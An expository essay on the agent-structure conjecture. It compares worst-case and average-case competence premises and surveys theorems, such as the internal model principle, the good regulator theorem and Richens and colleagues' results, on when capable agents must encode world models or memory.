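# Worst-case and average-case competence as premises for internal agent structure

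## The conjecture and three ways to state its competence premise

The agent-structure conjecture is that a system that reliably achieves its goals across many environments probably contains something like a world model and a search process. A world model is information from which one could predict the consequences of actions, and a search process finds actions by evaluating candidates or narrowing constraints. The idea comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Researchers in that field call any result that derives internal structure from a performance requirement a "selection theorem", and a proof of the conjecture would be a very general one.

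Whether the conclusion follows depends heavily on what "reliably" means. It could mean that a system succeeds in every environment of some class, on average over the class, or against an opponent who watches the system and changes the environment in response. A simple rule can meet one of these standards and fail another badly.

The conjecture also rests on a distinction between behaviour and structure. A system's behaviour is the function from what it observes to what it does, and its structure is the mechanism that computes that function. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page on agent foundations, illustrates the difference with x + x and 2x, and with quicksort and bubble sort, which return the same ordered list by quite different steps. The distinction matters for generalisation, because watching a system act like an agent on certain inputs does not establish what it will do on others.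 Knowing the mechanism would make its behaviour on those other inputs much easier to predict.

### From a question to a loose formalism

In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, according to LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts on the forum that hosted much of the discussion. He warned that neither term had a definition, and that the real task was to find definitions that make the answer yes, but not trivially so. In his longer version, the architecture could be in the program itself, in the program's causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to your attention. This covers some awkward cases, such as a giant lookup table (a list with one entry for each possible history of observations), which does no searching itself but may have required a search to write. Garrabrant was also inclined to count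 biological evolution as agent-like architecture.

Wentworth's version is narrower because it places the structure inside the system. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) adopts a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem with a proof or disproof. Kwa's premise is that a system steers distant parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with probability approaching 1 as model size or optimisation power grows.

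Readers soon came up with systems that steer the world without planning. One reader imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then uses an undisclosed software flaw to take over machines across the internet. It steers a great deal, but only until somebody patches the flaw. A commenter named Thane suggested requiring that the system *robustly* steer distant parts of the world, and had in mind cases as extreme as a thermostat that holds its temperature against a hostile civilisation. Wentworth added the word in a correction and explained that he had always intended it, but he did not define it. Most of the difficulty is now in working out what "robustly" means.

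Alex Altair then tried to say what kind of mathematical objects a theorem would be about. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) reports on a few months' work with a team of six and calls the result a loose formalism. The formalism starts with an environment class, which is the set of possible worlds, and a policy class, which is the set of candidate systems. A policy is the rule, in any form, that maps what a system has observed to its next action. At each step, the environment emits an observation, the policy updates its memory and emits an action, and the environment changes state in response. Altair runs every policy in every environment and records the resulting sequences of environment states. A performance measure turns all of a policy's sequences into a single number, and a filter discards the policies whose number is too low.

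The question is what the survivors have in common. Altair posits a function that scores each policy's degree of agent structure from 0 to 1, with an ideal agent at 1 and a lookup table perhaps at 0. He would like a theorem that gives every survivor a minimum score, with that minimum rising towards 1 as the runs get longer and the permitted shortfall from ideal performance gets smaller. A cap on the length of the policy's description is meant to keep lookup tables out. He also lists other forms that a theorem might take. Every policy that beats the average might have a positive amount of agent structure, or well-performing policies might end up containing a model of their particular environment. Agent structure might also turn out to be formally undecidable.

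Altair did not claim to have a conjecture in the strict sense, because he had given most of the objects a type but no definition. He would have been as pleased with a disproof as with a proof. Part of his motivation was that arguments about dangerous AI systems often rely on informal estimates of how many of the models that training could produce would be, say, deceptive. A theorem about which structures survive a performance filter would make such arguments more rigorous.

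### Regret and the three premises

To compare performance across environments of unequal difficulty, one needs a common scale. Write V(π, e) for the probability that policy π succeeds in environment e, and V_best(e) for the highest probability that any policy could reach there, assuming this is above zero. Regret is the shortfall as a fraction of the best:

```
regret(π, e) = 1 − V(π, e) / V_best(e)
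```

Regret is relative to the best possible policy, so bad luck that no policy could have avoided does not increase it. A regret of 0 is optimal and a regret of 1 is total failure. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and π succeeds 60% of the time, the regret of π is 0.25.

Now let E be the environment class, D a probability distribution over E, and δ the largest regret that the examiner will tolerate. Let σ stand for an opponent's rule, which picks the condition at each step from E after seeing the policy's earlier actions, and let Σ be the set of rules available to the opponent. Regret against σ compares π with the best that any policy could do against the same σ. The three premises are then:

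```
Worst-case:          maximum of regret(π, e) over all e in E   ≤ δ
Averaged:            mean of regret(π, e) for e drawn from D   ≤ δ
Adaptive-adversary:  maximum of regret(π, σ) over all σ in Σ   ≤ δ
```

The three versions of the premise differ in how and when the environment is chosen. In the average-case version, it is drawn at random from a distribution that was fixed without looking at the policy. The worst-case version amounts to letting an adversary read the policy and choose one environment before the run starts. In the adaptive version, the adversary keeps choosing during the run.

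A policy that satisfies the worst-case premise also satisfies the averaged premise for every distribution over the same class, since a mean cannot exceed a maximum. Success against an adaptive adversary implies worst-case success, provided that Σ includes the rules that pick one environment and stay with it. Neither converse holds in general. One could also treat each opponent's rule σ as an environment, because environments already respond to actions. The adaptive-adversary premise is then a worst-case premise over a larger class, and the substantive question is whether it is reasonable to demand success in that class.

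Published theorems use both of the simpler forms, often with goals in place of environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, fix one environment and consider every composite goal up to some depth, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. This condition can be rearranged into the worst-case formula above, with goals substituted for e.

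"Every goal" can mean all goals or only those in a chosen subset, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines the same kind of bound relative to any such subset. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses the definition of regret given here but bounds its mean over a distribution of histories and prediction tests, in deliberate contrast to the worst-case assumption. Richens and colleagues also consider an averaged version, arguing that a realistic agent may be highly competent at some goals of a given depth and fail completely at others.

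### Wall-following in a thousand mazes

Altair's example of an environment class that is too easy is a set of mazes without loops. Every wall in such a maze connects to the outer wall, so a walker who keeps one hand on the wall passes through every corridor and must reach the goal. Wall-following is a narrow heuristic, a simple rule that works without modelling the environment or searching. Its regret is 0 in every maze of the class, so it satisfies the worst-case premise with the tightest possible bound. Requiring success in every environment therefore does little to select for agent structure if all the environments share a feature that a narrow heuristic can exploit.

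Now take a class of 1,000 mazes. In 990 of them wall-following reaches the goal. In the other 10 the goal stands on a detached island, beside a block of wall that open floor separates from the rest, and the walker goes round and round the outer wall without ever touching it. Count a run as a success if the walker arrives within some generous time limit. (Without a limit, a walker who turned at random would eventually reach every goal and so pass even the worst-case premise.) Every maze has an open route to its goal, so the best achievable success probability is 1 throughout, and the wall-follower's regret is 0 in 990 mazes and 1 in 10. If all the mazes are equally likely:

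```
average regret     = (990 × 0 + 10 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.01
worst-case regret  = 1
```

The wall-follower passes a test that draws mazes at random and allows an average regret of 0.01, but it fails a test that requires regret below 1 in every maze. To rule out total failure in even a single maze, the average-regret test would need a bound below 0.001, and for a class of a million mazes the bound would have to be a thousand times tighter. The average also depends on the distribution of mazes as well as on the walker. If island mazes made up half the draws, the same rule would have an average regret of 0.5.

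The worst-case figure also has a weakness, because it would be 1 whether the rule failed in 10 mazes or in all 1,000. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to uniform bounds in *World Models in Pieces* for much the same reason, since a few badly handled transitions can determine the failure rate of an otherwise capable agent.

An adaptive adversary could defeat wall-following even without starting from an island maze. In most loop-free mazes, it would only need to wait until the walker is following a stretch of wall far from the goal, then knock a gap that detaches that stretch, leaving the walker circling it. A walker who chalks the floor would notice the marks and try another way. Because wall-following is deterministic, the adversary could have scheduled the gap in advance, so watching the walker helps more against a policy that randomises.

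Altair's text contains both an averaged and a worst-case idea of performance. The averaged one is expected utility, which he suggests as the most natural measure. It requires a probability for each environment, and he would give less weight to environments that take longer to describe. The worst-case idea appears later, when he proposes requiring policies to be "robust" in order to exclude lookup tables. He reasons that for any finite table there may be a bigger environment class in which the table lacks the entries it needs and does badly, whereas a policy with agent structure might generalise.

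The two suggestions conflict. Adding 10 island mazes to 990 easy ones enlarges the class in this way, and it raises the wall-follower's worst-case regret from 0 to 1 but its average regret only from 0 to 0.01. If the new environments are complicated, weighting by description length makes the increase in average regret even smaller. Enlarging the class rules out a narrow policy only if failure in the new environments counts regardless of their weight, or if the distribution gives them substantial weight.

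### Three things that "structure" can mean

The conjecture's conclusion is as ambiguous as its premise. Researchers have used "structure" to mean a world model that the policy encodes, a memory that distinguishes between situations, and a separate search process that uses a model.

A policy encodes a world model if an outsider could compute one from it. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a bounded-error approximation of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. They derive this approximation from the agent's choices alone, and state that they prove an encoded model exists, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

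Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, count the bits of information an optimal policy carries about its environment, regardless of what form the model takes. An observer starts with a uniform prior over environments with n states and m actions. There are m^n deterministic policies that choose an action based only on the current state, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of m^n, which is n log m bits. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits about an environment that takes 360 independent probabilities to describe. So an optimal policy for one reward function has to reflect something about its environment, but possibly not much.

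Memory is a different requirement. Nayebi treats it as a summary of the agent's history, and the agent's decisions can depend on that history only through the summary. If the summary merges two histories that call for opposite choices, the agent will get at least one of them wrong. Low regret therefore requires the memory to distinguish them, but only if the evaluation includes situations where the difference matters. For example, an agent in a maze that must turn left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second has to remember which visit it is on, but it doesn't need to predict where either turn leads.

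Wentworth asks for much more. He defines a search process as a subsystem that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It need not enumerate every possible action, but it should be modular, exchanging information with the rest of the system only by receiving goals and returning plans. The world model should also be a subsystem, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

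One commenter on his post doubted that competence could force such a clean division between modelling and planning, and described an algorithm to show why. The algorithm keeps a single plan and repeatedly samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each on how good a model it is, and nudges the plan in the direction that would be better according to each model, in proportion to the scores. The commenter expected this to reach the same plan as an agent with the clean division, though with more computation, and it never stores a best guess about the world. The commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most computationally efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

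So a premise may support a conclusion about one kind of structure but not another. A lookup table that performed well enough on Richens and colleagues' goals would do no searching, but it would encode an accurate world model, because their derivation uses only the policy's choices, not how it produces them. They acknowledge that, conversely, an agent may have a good world model but plan so badly with it that it fails the competence premise, in which case their method is not guaranteed to recover the model.

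Wentworth gives solutions no credit for showing behavioural equivalence. He would also reject a theorem that assumes an environment with no hidden state, as Richens and colleagues do. By his standards, a proof that competent policies encode world models leaves the original problem open, however weak its competence premise.

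## The case for requiring success in every environment

A system can do well on average while failing in some environments, as the wall-follower does in mazes with islands. A performance bound that must hold in every environment rules this out. Wherever the right action depends on some fact about the world, a system ignorant of that fact will break the bound in some environment where the fact matters. So if the class of environments is varied enough, we should be able to infer what a system must know from its success throughout the class. Several theorems do this, the oldest of which comes from engineering.

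### The internal model principle

Control theory studies devices, such as thermostats and cruise controls, that hold some quantity at a target. In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved what they called the internal model principle. It applies to linear controllers that must drive an error to zero despite a persistent disturbance, even if the parameters of the controlled system change slightly. Any such controller must use feedback from the quantity it regulates, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance.

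A one-line system is enough to show the idea:

```
x = b·u + d,   with d = 1 and a target of x = 0
```

Here u is the controller's output, d is a constant disturbance, and b is how strongly the output acts on x. A designer who knows that b = 1 can set u = −1 and leave it there, which makes the error 0 without the device measuring anything. But if b has some other value, the error stays at 1 − b. An integrator instead keeps changing u in proportion to the current error (du/dt = −kx, with k positive). It can settle only where x = 0, and for every positive b it does settle there, at u = −1/b. If b is negative, the correction goes the wrong way and the error grows.

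The integrator is an internal model in a fairly limited sense. It holds a constant value when it has no input, so it has the same dynamics as the constant disturbance. The loop would need an oscillator to counter a disturbance that oscillated at a known frequency, and the oscillator would have to match that frequency. Neither device contains a model of the system it controls.

The integrator is necessary only because b varies and the test allows no error. Suppose b is uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1.1. The fixed input u = −1 then has a mean absolute error of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.1, so it passes an averaged test with a tolerance of 0.05 and a worst-case test with a tolerance of 0.1. Proportional feedback, u = −Kx, is even harder to exclude. Its error settles at 1/(1 + bK), which is at most about 0.011 over the same range when K = 100, and a larger K can make the error as small as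 one likes, but never 0. This controller has no integrator and so no model of the disturbance. The yes-or-no conclusion of the internal model principle therefore fails for any tolerance above zero. A useful theorem about agents in general needs a conclusion that weakens gradually as the tolerance grows.

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), an older result with a similar slogan, gives less support. It supposedly shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it only shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state, such as the fixed input u = −1, would then count as a model.

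### Causal models from decisions under intervention

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, obtained a graded conclusion by varying the environment through interventions. Their environment is a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with each variable's probabilities given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. A mixture picks one of several interventions at random, with stated probabilities, and applies it.

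The agent makes a single decision and knows which mixture is in force. Its regret must be at most δ under every mixture, where regret is now the absolute shortfall in expected utility, not the fraction used above. Richens and Everitt prove that one can then use the agent's decisions alone to compute an approximate causal model of the variables that influence its utility. At zero regret the model is exact. For small δ, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and the graph may lack some weak causal arrows.

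The method is to find the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a technician who must say whether a light in another room is on, and who scores 1 for a correct answer. If nobody interferes, the light is on with probability p = 0.8, but the examiner does not know this. The examiner announces that with probability q somebody will force the light off, and that otherwise nobody will touch it. The chance that it is on is now (1 − q)p. A technician with zero regret answers "on" while this chance is above one half and "off" once it is below, so the answer changes at q = 0.375. The examiner solves (1 − 0.375)p = 0.5 and gets p = 0.8 without ever having seen the light. (For a p below one half, the examiner would mix in forcing the light on.)

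Now suppose the technician has a regret of up to 0.1. The two answers differ in expected score by |2(1 − q)p − 1|, so the technician may give the worse answer whenever the chance that the light is on is between 0.45 and 0.55. The technician can then switch answers anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so the examiner's estimate of p will be between 0.73 and 0.89.

The same procedure reveals causal direction. The examiner forces a switch up, finds the q at which the answer changes, then forces the switch down and finds it again. If the two values of q differ, the switch influences the light. If the "switch" is instead an indicator that reports whether the light is on, forcing it has no effect on the light, so the answer changes at the same q both times, even though indicator and light always agree in ordinary operation. Observational data would fit an arrow in either direction, but a technician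 who does well under all these interventions has to know which one is right.

The bound needs to cover every mixture here because the examiner cannot know in advance which q will be critical. A technician who answered at random for q between 0.3 and 0.5 could hide the value of p, and an averaged bound would allow this if such mixtures were rare.

Several assumptions limit the result. The decision must be unmediated, meaning that it affects utility directly and not by changing the environment first. Classification and prediction satisfy this, but an agent moving through a maze does not. At least one change in the environment's probabilities must change the best policy, since otherwise there is no change of mind to find. The variables must include all common causes, and the examiner must know the utility function. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments, where the exceptions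 form a set of measure zero in the space of possible parameters. One exception is a variable that affects the spread of the payoff but never its mean, so that no intervention on it ever changes the best decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to mediated decisions, according to Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies whose regret under the same interventions is proportional to the model's error. So in their setting, having a causal model and being able to adapt everywhere require the same information.

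### Every goal in one environment

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions change the world, and it varies the goal while keeping the environment the same. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy. Each sub-goal must be satisfied now, at the next step or eventually, and the regret bound δ applies to every composite goal up to depth n.

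Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The proof recovers p with diagnostic goals, which are built so that the agent's choice of action reveals what its policy implies about p. Each goal lets the agent choose between two bets on the same N trials. In every trial, the agent goes to s, takes action a and sees whether it arrives at s′. The agent bets on arriving at most k times by opening with action a, or on arriving more than k times by opening with a different action b.

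The opening action commits the agent to one of the bets. With no time limit, the agent can always get back to s between trials eventually. The number of arrivals, X, therefore has a binomial distribution that depends only on N and p, and the best achievable chances of winning the two bets are P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). At k = N the first bet cannot lose, while for small k the second is usually better. The examiner asks about each k in turn, starting from 0, and records the first value k* at which the agent opens with a. An optimal agent switches at the median of X, which is within 1 of Np, so k*/N estimates p.

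An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, but only while the two bets are fairly close:

```
opens with a   ⇒   P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)·P(X > k)
opens with b   ⇒   P(X > k) ≥ (1 − δ)·P(X ≤ k)
```

A binomial variable rarely falls far from its mean, and a standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality) turns this into a limit on how far k* can be from Np. A series of N trials takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, because each trial has two sub-goals and the opening action is one more. In terms of the depth n, the resulting bound is Theorem 1 of the paper, where p̂ is the estimate:

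```
|p̂ − p|  ≤  √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.42/80 and its square root is about 0.07. The actual error is smaller. A depth of 101 allows 50 trials, and given the binomial probabilities, an agent with regret of at most 0.2 must open with b for every k up to 13 and with a for every k from 15 onwards. The estimate must therefore be 0.28 or 0.30. Even with δ = 0.9, which requires the agent to reach only a tenth of the best achievable success rate, the switch must come between k = 11 and k = 19, and the estimate must be between 0.22 and 0.38.

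This tolerance of failure is perhaps the theorem's most surprising feature. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent that fails most of the time at very long goals must still encode an accurate model in its policy, provided its success rate never falls below a fixed fraction of the best achievable. For small δ and large n, the error falls faster than in the general formula, as the sum of a term of order δ/√n and one of order 1/n.

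An agent can succeed on every goal up to a given depth without having learned about rare transitions. Suppose that action a leads to s′ only 1% of the time. The chance of no arrivals in 50 trials is 0.61, so even an optimal agent opens with a at k = 0, and the examiner's estimate is 0. At this depth, the examiner cannot use these diagnostic goals to distinguish any probability below about 0.014 from zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that for any finite depth there can be low-probability transitions that the agent need not have learned. One of these might be an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

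Success on every goal also requires less knowledge than success in every environment. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, one of which influences the other within a single time step. An agent can be optimal for every goal if it knows the joint transition probabilities, but almost all such probabilities are compatible with an influence in either direction. To cope with interventions on the two variables, as in the earlier theorem, an agent would need to know which one influences the other.

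### Which goals do the work

Even zero worst-case regret implies nothing about an environment's transition probabilities if it is measured over the wrong goals. Theorem 2 of the same paper shows this for myopic agents, which pursue only goals that the next state must satisfy. An optimal policy for such goals is a table that lists, for each current state and set of target states, an action with the highest chance of landing in the set. If all actions had the same effects, every table would be optimal, whatever those effects were. The table is therefore consistent with any value between 0 and 1 for any transition probability.

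This resembles wall-following in loop-free mazes, where an agent can always succeed without knowing the layout. Longer goals reveal more because a one-step goal only makes the agent compare one action with another. In the two-bet goals, the opening action only signals which bet the agent chooses, and both bets concern the same transition, so the agent has to compare p with a threshold that the examiner can adjust.

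Richens and colleagues point out that their proof requires the regret bound to hold on only a small subset of goals, about n of them, and that many other subsets would probably work too. In the 50-trial example there are 51 thresholds, and a binary search would find the switch in about six questions. The examiner then repeats this for each transition. Richens and colleagues take this to mean that an agent that masters certain sets of simple tasks has, in principle, enough knowledge to generalise to any task.

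Even if a few dozen diagnostic goals per transition are enough, an examiner who doesn't know which goals they are has reason to require success on every goal. Santiago Cifuentes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, puts the number of goals of depth n on the order of 2^(2^(n·|S|·|A|)), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With two states, two actions and a depth of 3, the formula gives 2^4096. A policy can treat each goal separately, so it could mishandle all the diagnostic goals and handle everything else well. If the examiner drew goals uniformly from so large a set, that policy's average regret would be practically zero, whereas a regret bound on every goal would cover the diagnostic ones.

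It is also natural to require success without exceptions in some situations. Richens and colleagues mention an agent that gets only one attempt at each task, perhaps because failure would kill it. Such an agent cannot make up for a failure on one task with successes on others, so a regret bound on each task describes its situation quite well.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. Cifuentes drops both assumptions, starting with the first. Randomising makes a difference because an agent can hedge. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the two bets and then plays the chosen bet as well as possible, it wins with probability exactly one half, whatever p is. No policy can do better than 1, so its regret is at most one half on every one of these goals, and its choices reveal nothing. The theorem for randomising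 agents therefore requires δ < 1/2. The examiner now looks for the threshold at which the agent begins to favour a over b, and with N trials the error satisfies:

```
|p̂ − p|  ≤  √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N,    where L = log( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )
```

For p = 0.3, N = 50 and δ = 0.2, this gives about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a deterministic agent. So an agent that randomises can use a somewhat coarser model, but it still needs a model.

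Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. This is surprising because the observation could be identical in every state, leaving the agent with no idea where it is. The bound still holds because the diagnostic goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random, trying every action, will eventually take action a in state s as many times as the goal requires. It wins its bet with the same probability as an agent that navigates expertly. An agent needs to know only the value of p, to make its opening choice.

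Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can achieve one of these goals without knowing it, because the goals refer to true states that the agent cannot see. If the goals referred to observations instead, and all states looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. These caveats suggest that the original result's diagnostic goals test whether a policy has the right odds for each transition, but not whether the agent can navigate the environment.

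Cifuentes's last result uses goals with only two sequences, whereas the original proof uses goals with a huge number of them, one for each order in which the arrivals could occur. The agent must either open with a and then arrive at s′ on r trials in a row, which has probability p^r, or open with b and then miss s′ on m trials in a row, which has probability (1 − p)^m. If p is again 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three misses (0.343) to one arrival (0.3), but prefers one arrival to four misses (0.240). From these two choices, the examiner can infer that p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. In general, the error falls in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem, and the proof needs only a number of goals proportional to n. Cifuentes proves this for deterministic policies with δ below one half, and suspects that it also holds for larger δ.

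Goyal and Yadav take a different approach to hidden states in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. (A POMDP is a decision process in which the agent does not fully see the state.) They assume that the environment resets between episodes, so an examiner can repeatedly recreate the same history and probe the agent from it. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations, whereas Cifuentes recovers transitions between the hidden states themselves. The resets only need to return the agent to roughly the same belief state, meaning the probabilities that its history supports for each hidden state. This approximation adds a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially.

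### Hidden domains

In all these theorems, the agent receives a description of its task, either a goal or a mixture of interventions. Yamin and colleagues study an agent that knows its goal but not which of several environments, or domains, it is in. It must infer the domain from what happens to it, and anything it infers must be in its memory when it acts.

Their first theorem concerns two domains with a shared bottleneck, a state that any near-optimal policy is likely to reach in both. At the bottleneck, the good actions for one domain are bad in the other. Let ρ be the minimum probability of reaching the bottleneck, g the minimum loss in value from a bad action there, and γ^t the discount that applies to rewards at the time t when the agent arrives. Suppose that in both domains the agent's expected value is within ε of the best possible. Then the distributions of its memory at the bottleneck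 must differ between the domains:

```
distance between memory distributions  ≥  1 − η₁ − η₂,    where η = ε/(ρ·γ^t·g) in each domain
```

The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With ρ = 1, γ^t = 0.9, g = 1 and ε = 0.09 in both domains, each η is 0.1 and the distance must be at least 0.8.

If the agent took a bad action at the bottleneck with probability above η, it could gain more than ε by switching to a good one, which contradicts the assumption that it is within ε of the best possible value. So it takes good actions with probability at least 1 − η in each domain. No action is good in both domains, and the agent's choice depends on its past only through its memory, so its memory must differ between the two domains.

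The theorem depends on the agent being near-optimal in both domains. If only average performance counted and the second domain were rare, an agent with no memory could ignore that domain with little effect on its score, much as the wall-follower ignores island mazes.

Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. In the normal domain, the "up" and "down" actions work as labelled. In the other domain, they are swapped. The agent is told which arm to reach but not which domain it is in. No policy without memory can exceed a 50% success rate across the two domains. The memoryless network they trained reached only 19%, because it often stayed around the fork until time ran out. A network that received its last few steps as input reached 88%, and two recurrent networks reached 75% and 78%.

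They then tried to predict the domain from each network's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, the predictions were no better than chance. After a network entered an arm and returned, accuracy was 97% to 100% for the networks with memory and exactly 50% for the one without.

The first-visit result also shows that success in every environment can be impossible if the agent must act before it has any evidence of which one it is in. Nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains, so no agent's memory can differ between them when it first reaches the fork. By the theorem, no agent can then be close enough to optimal in both domains for the first-visit guarantee to apply. This is because the agent is compared in each domain with the best policy for that domain, which is in effect chosen with the domain already known.

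Distinct memories do not amount to a world model either, because an agent could store a single bit for "normal" or "swapped" and nothing about what either arm contains. To recover transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory contains enough to predict the values of a set of one-step probe goals. They checked this by training a separate network to predict the next position at the fork from an agent's memory and action. Its error rate was 17% with the better of the two recurrent networks, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. With the memoryless network, it did no better than that guess.

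### One failed goal

The main objection to the worst-case premise is that a single failure can make it uninformative. In Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the factor (1 − δ) is in the denominator, so the bound is infinite at δ = 1. An agent that is certain to fail one achievable goal has a worst-case regret of 1, so the theorem implies nothing about the agent's model, however well it does on every other goal. There are so many goals at even modest depths that it would be surprising if any trained system had no such failure, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained all had at least one.

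The remark about small subsets helps because failures outside the diagnostic goals do no harm, but a failure inside them can still be serious. Suppose again that p = 0.3 and there are 50 trials, and that an agent chooses optimally at every threshold except k = 2, where it opens with a. It is then betting that it will arrive at s′ at most twice, when the expected number is 15. Its chance of winning is less than 1 in 100,000, so its regret on this goal is almost 1. The examiner stops at the first threshold where the agent opens with a, and so estimates p as 2/50, or 0.04.

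Yet the policy still contains the right value. An examiner looking at all 51 answers would see one stray choice and then a clean switch at 15, and would estimate 0.30. The agent's mean regret over the 51 goals is about 0.02, which describes the agent much better than its maximum regret of 1. Nayebi bounds the mean for this sort of reason.

A defender of the worst-case premise could accept the example but still resist the conclusion, because a mean treats two different kinds of failure alike. The stray answer looks harmless because the other 50 answers are about the same probability and contradict it. Failures in island mazes are also few, but the wall-follower's behavior in the other 990 mazes does not make up for its lack of knowledge about islands.

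## The case for requiring success on average

An averaged premise has the large practical advantage that people can check it. Developers usually train a system by lowering its average loss over sampled data, and a test score is usually an average over sampled tasks. If an examiner draws 10,000 goals at random and knows the best achievable result on each, the sample's mean regret will be within about 0.01 of the true average, with 95% confidence. No such sample can confirm a bound on every goal. If a system succeeds on all of 300 randomly drawn goals, the examiner can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of goals, but not that it fails on none.

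In practice, a trained agent probably violates the regret bound on some goals, as every agent that Richens and colleagues trained did. No trained system of any generality is known to satisfy a regret bound on every goal, so we need theorems that start from average performance to infer anything about the systems people build.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) bases its good regulator theorem on a statistical measure of success. In its set-up, a system is in some random state S, a regulator sees S and responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, so the outcome is as predictable as any regulator could make it.

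If a regulator sometimes brings about outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state, it could instead always bring about whichever is more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, and so lower its entropy. A regulator that has reached the lowest possible entropy must therefore get the same outcome every time it meets the same state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby count choosing among them at random as unnecessary complexity. So the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each state. They call it a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

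Richens and colleagues objected that a constant policy would count as a model under Conant and Ashby's definition, because a constant function is still a function. For example, suppose a window blind regulates the brightness of a room. If the blind is open, the room is bright on sunny days and dim on cloudy ones, and if it is closed, the room is always dark. Keeping the blind closed gives an outcome entropy of 0, so the simplest optimal regulator keeps it closed in all weather, and by the definition this regulator is a model of the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* also mentions the constant case, and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about random variables that has little to do with models.

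Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copies S would count as a model, since the proof assumes that the regulator sees S perfectly. In the comments, one reader added that low entropy need not be good. If streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator that does nothing may achieve the most predictable outcome. Others replied that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success as low entropy, and that one can translate a utility into an entropy by choosing a suitable outcome variable. The reply addresses the dark room, since a better outcome variable would penalise darkness, but it does not address the constant policy. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also point out in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

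### Storing information before the game is known

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first let the regulator see only some data X that bears on S, and had it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. Two sets of data that support the same probabilities for S then pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to them in the same way. Its choices match those of a system that works out the posterior, meaning the probabilities for S given the data, and then acts on the posterior alone. (Wentworth was unsure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* contains a proof of a version for that case.)

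But this is only a match in behaviour, and the regulator might make the same choices without computing a posterior. To draw a conclusion about its internal structure, Wentworth has the information arrive in two rounds. The regulator first sees X and stores a summary M. It then sees Y, which determines the game, and must choose its action using only M and Y.

Suppose a gambler watches nine tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, then chooses between two ways to win the same prize. One is to bet that the next toss will be heads, and the other is to take a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning. If the gambler initially considered every bias equally likely, the probability of heads after seeing h heads is (h + 1)/11, and the coin is the better choice whenever this exceeds the ticket's chance.

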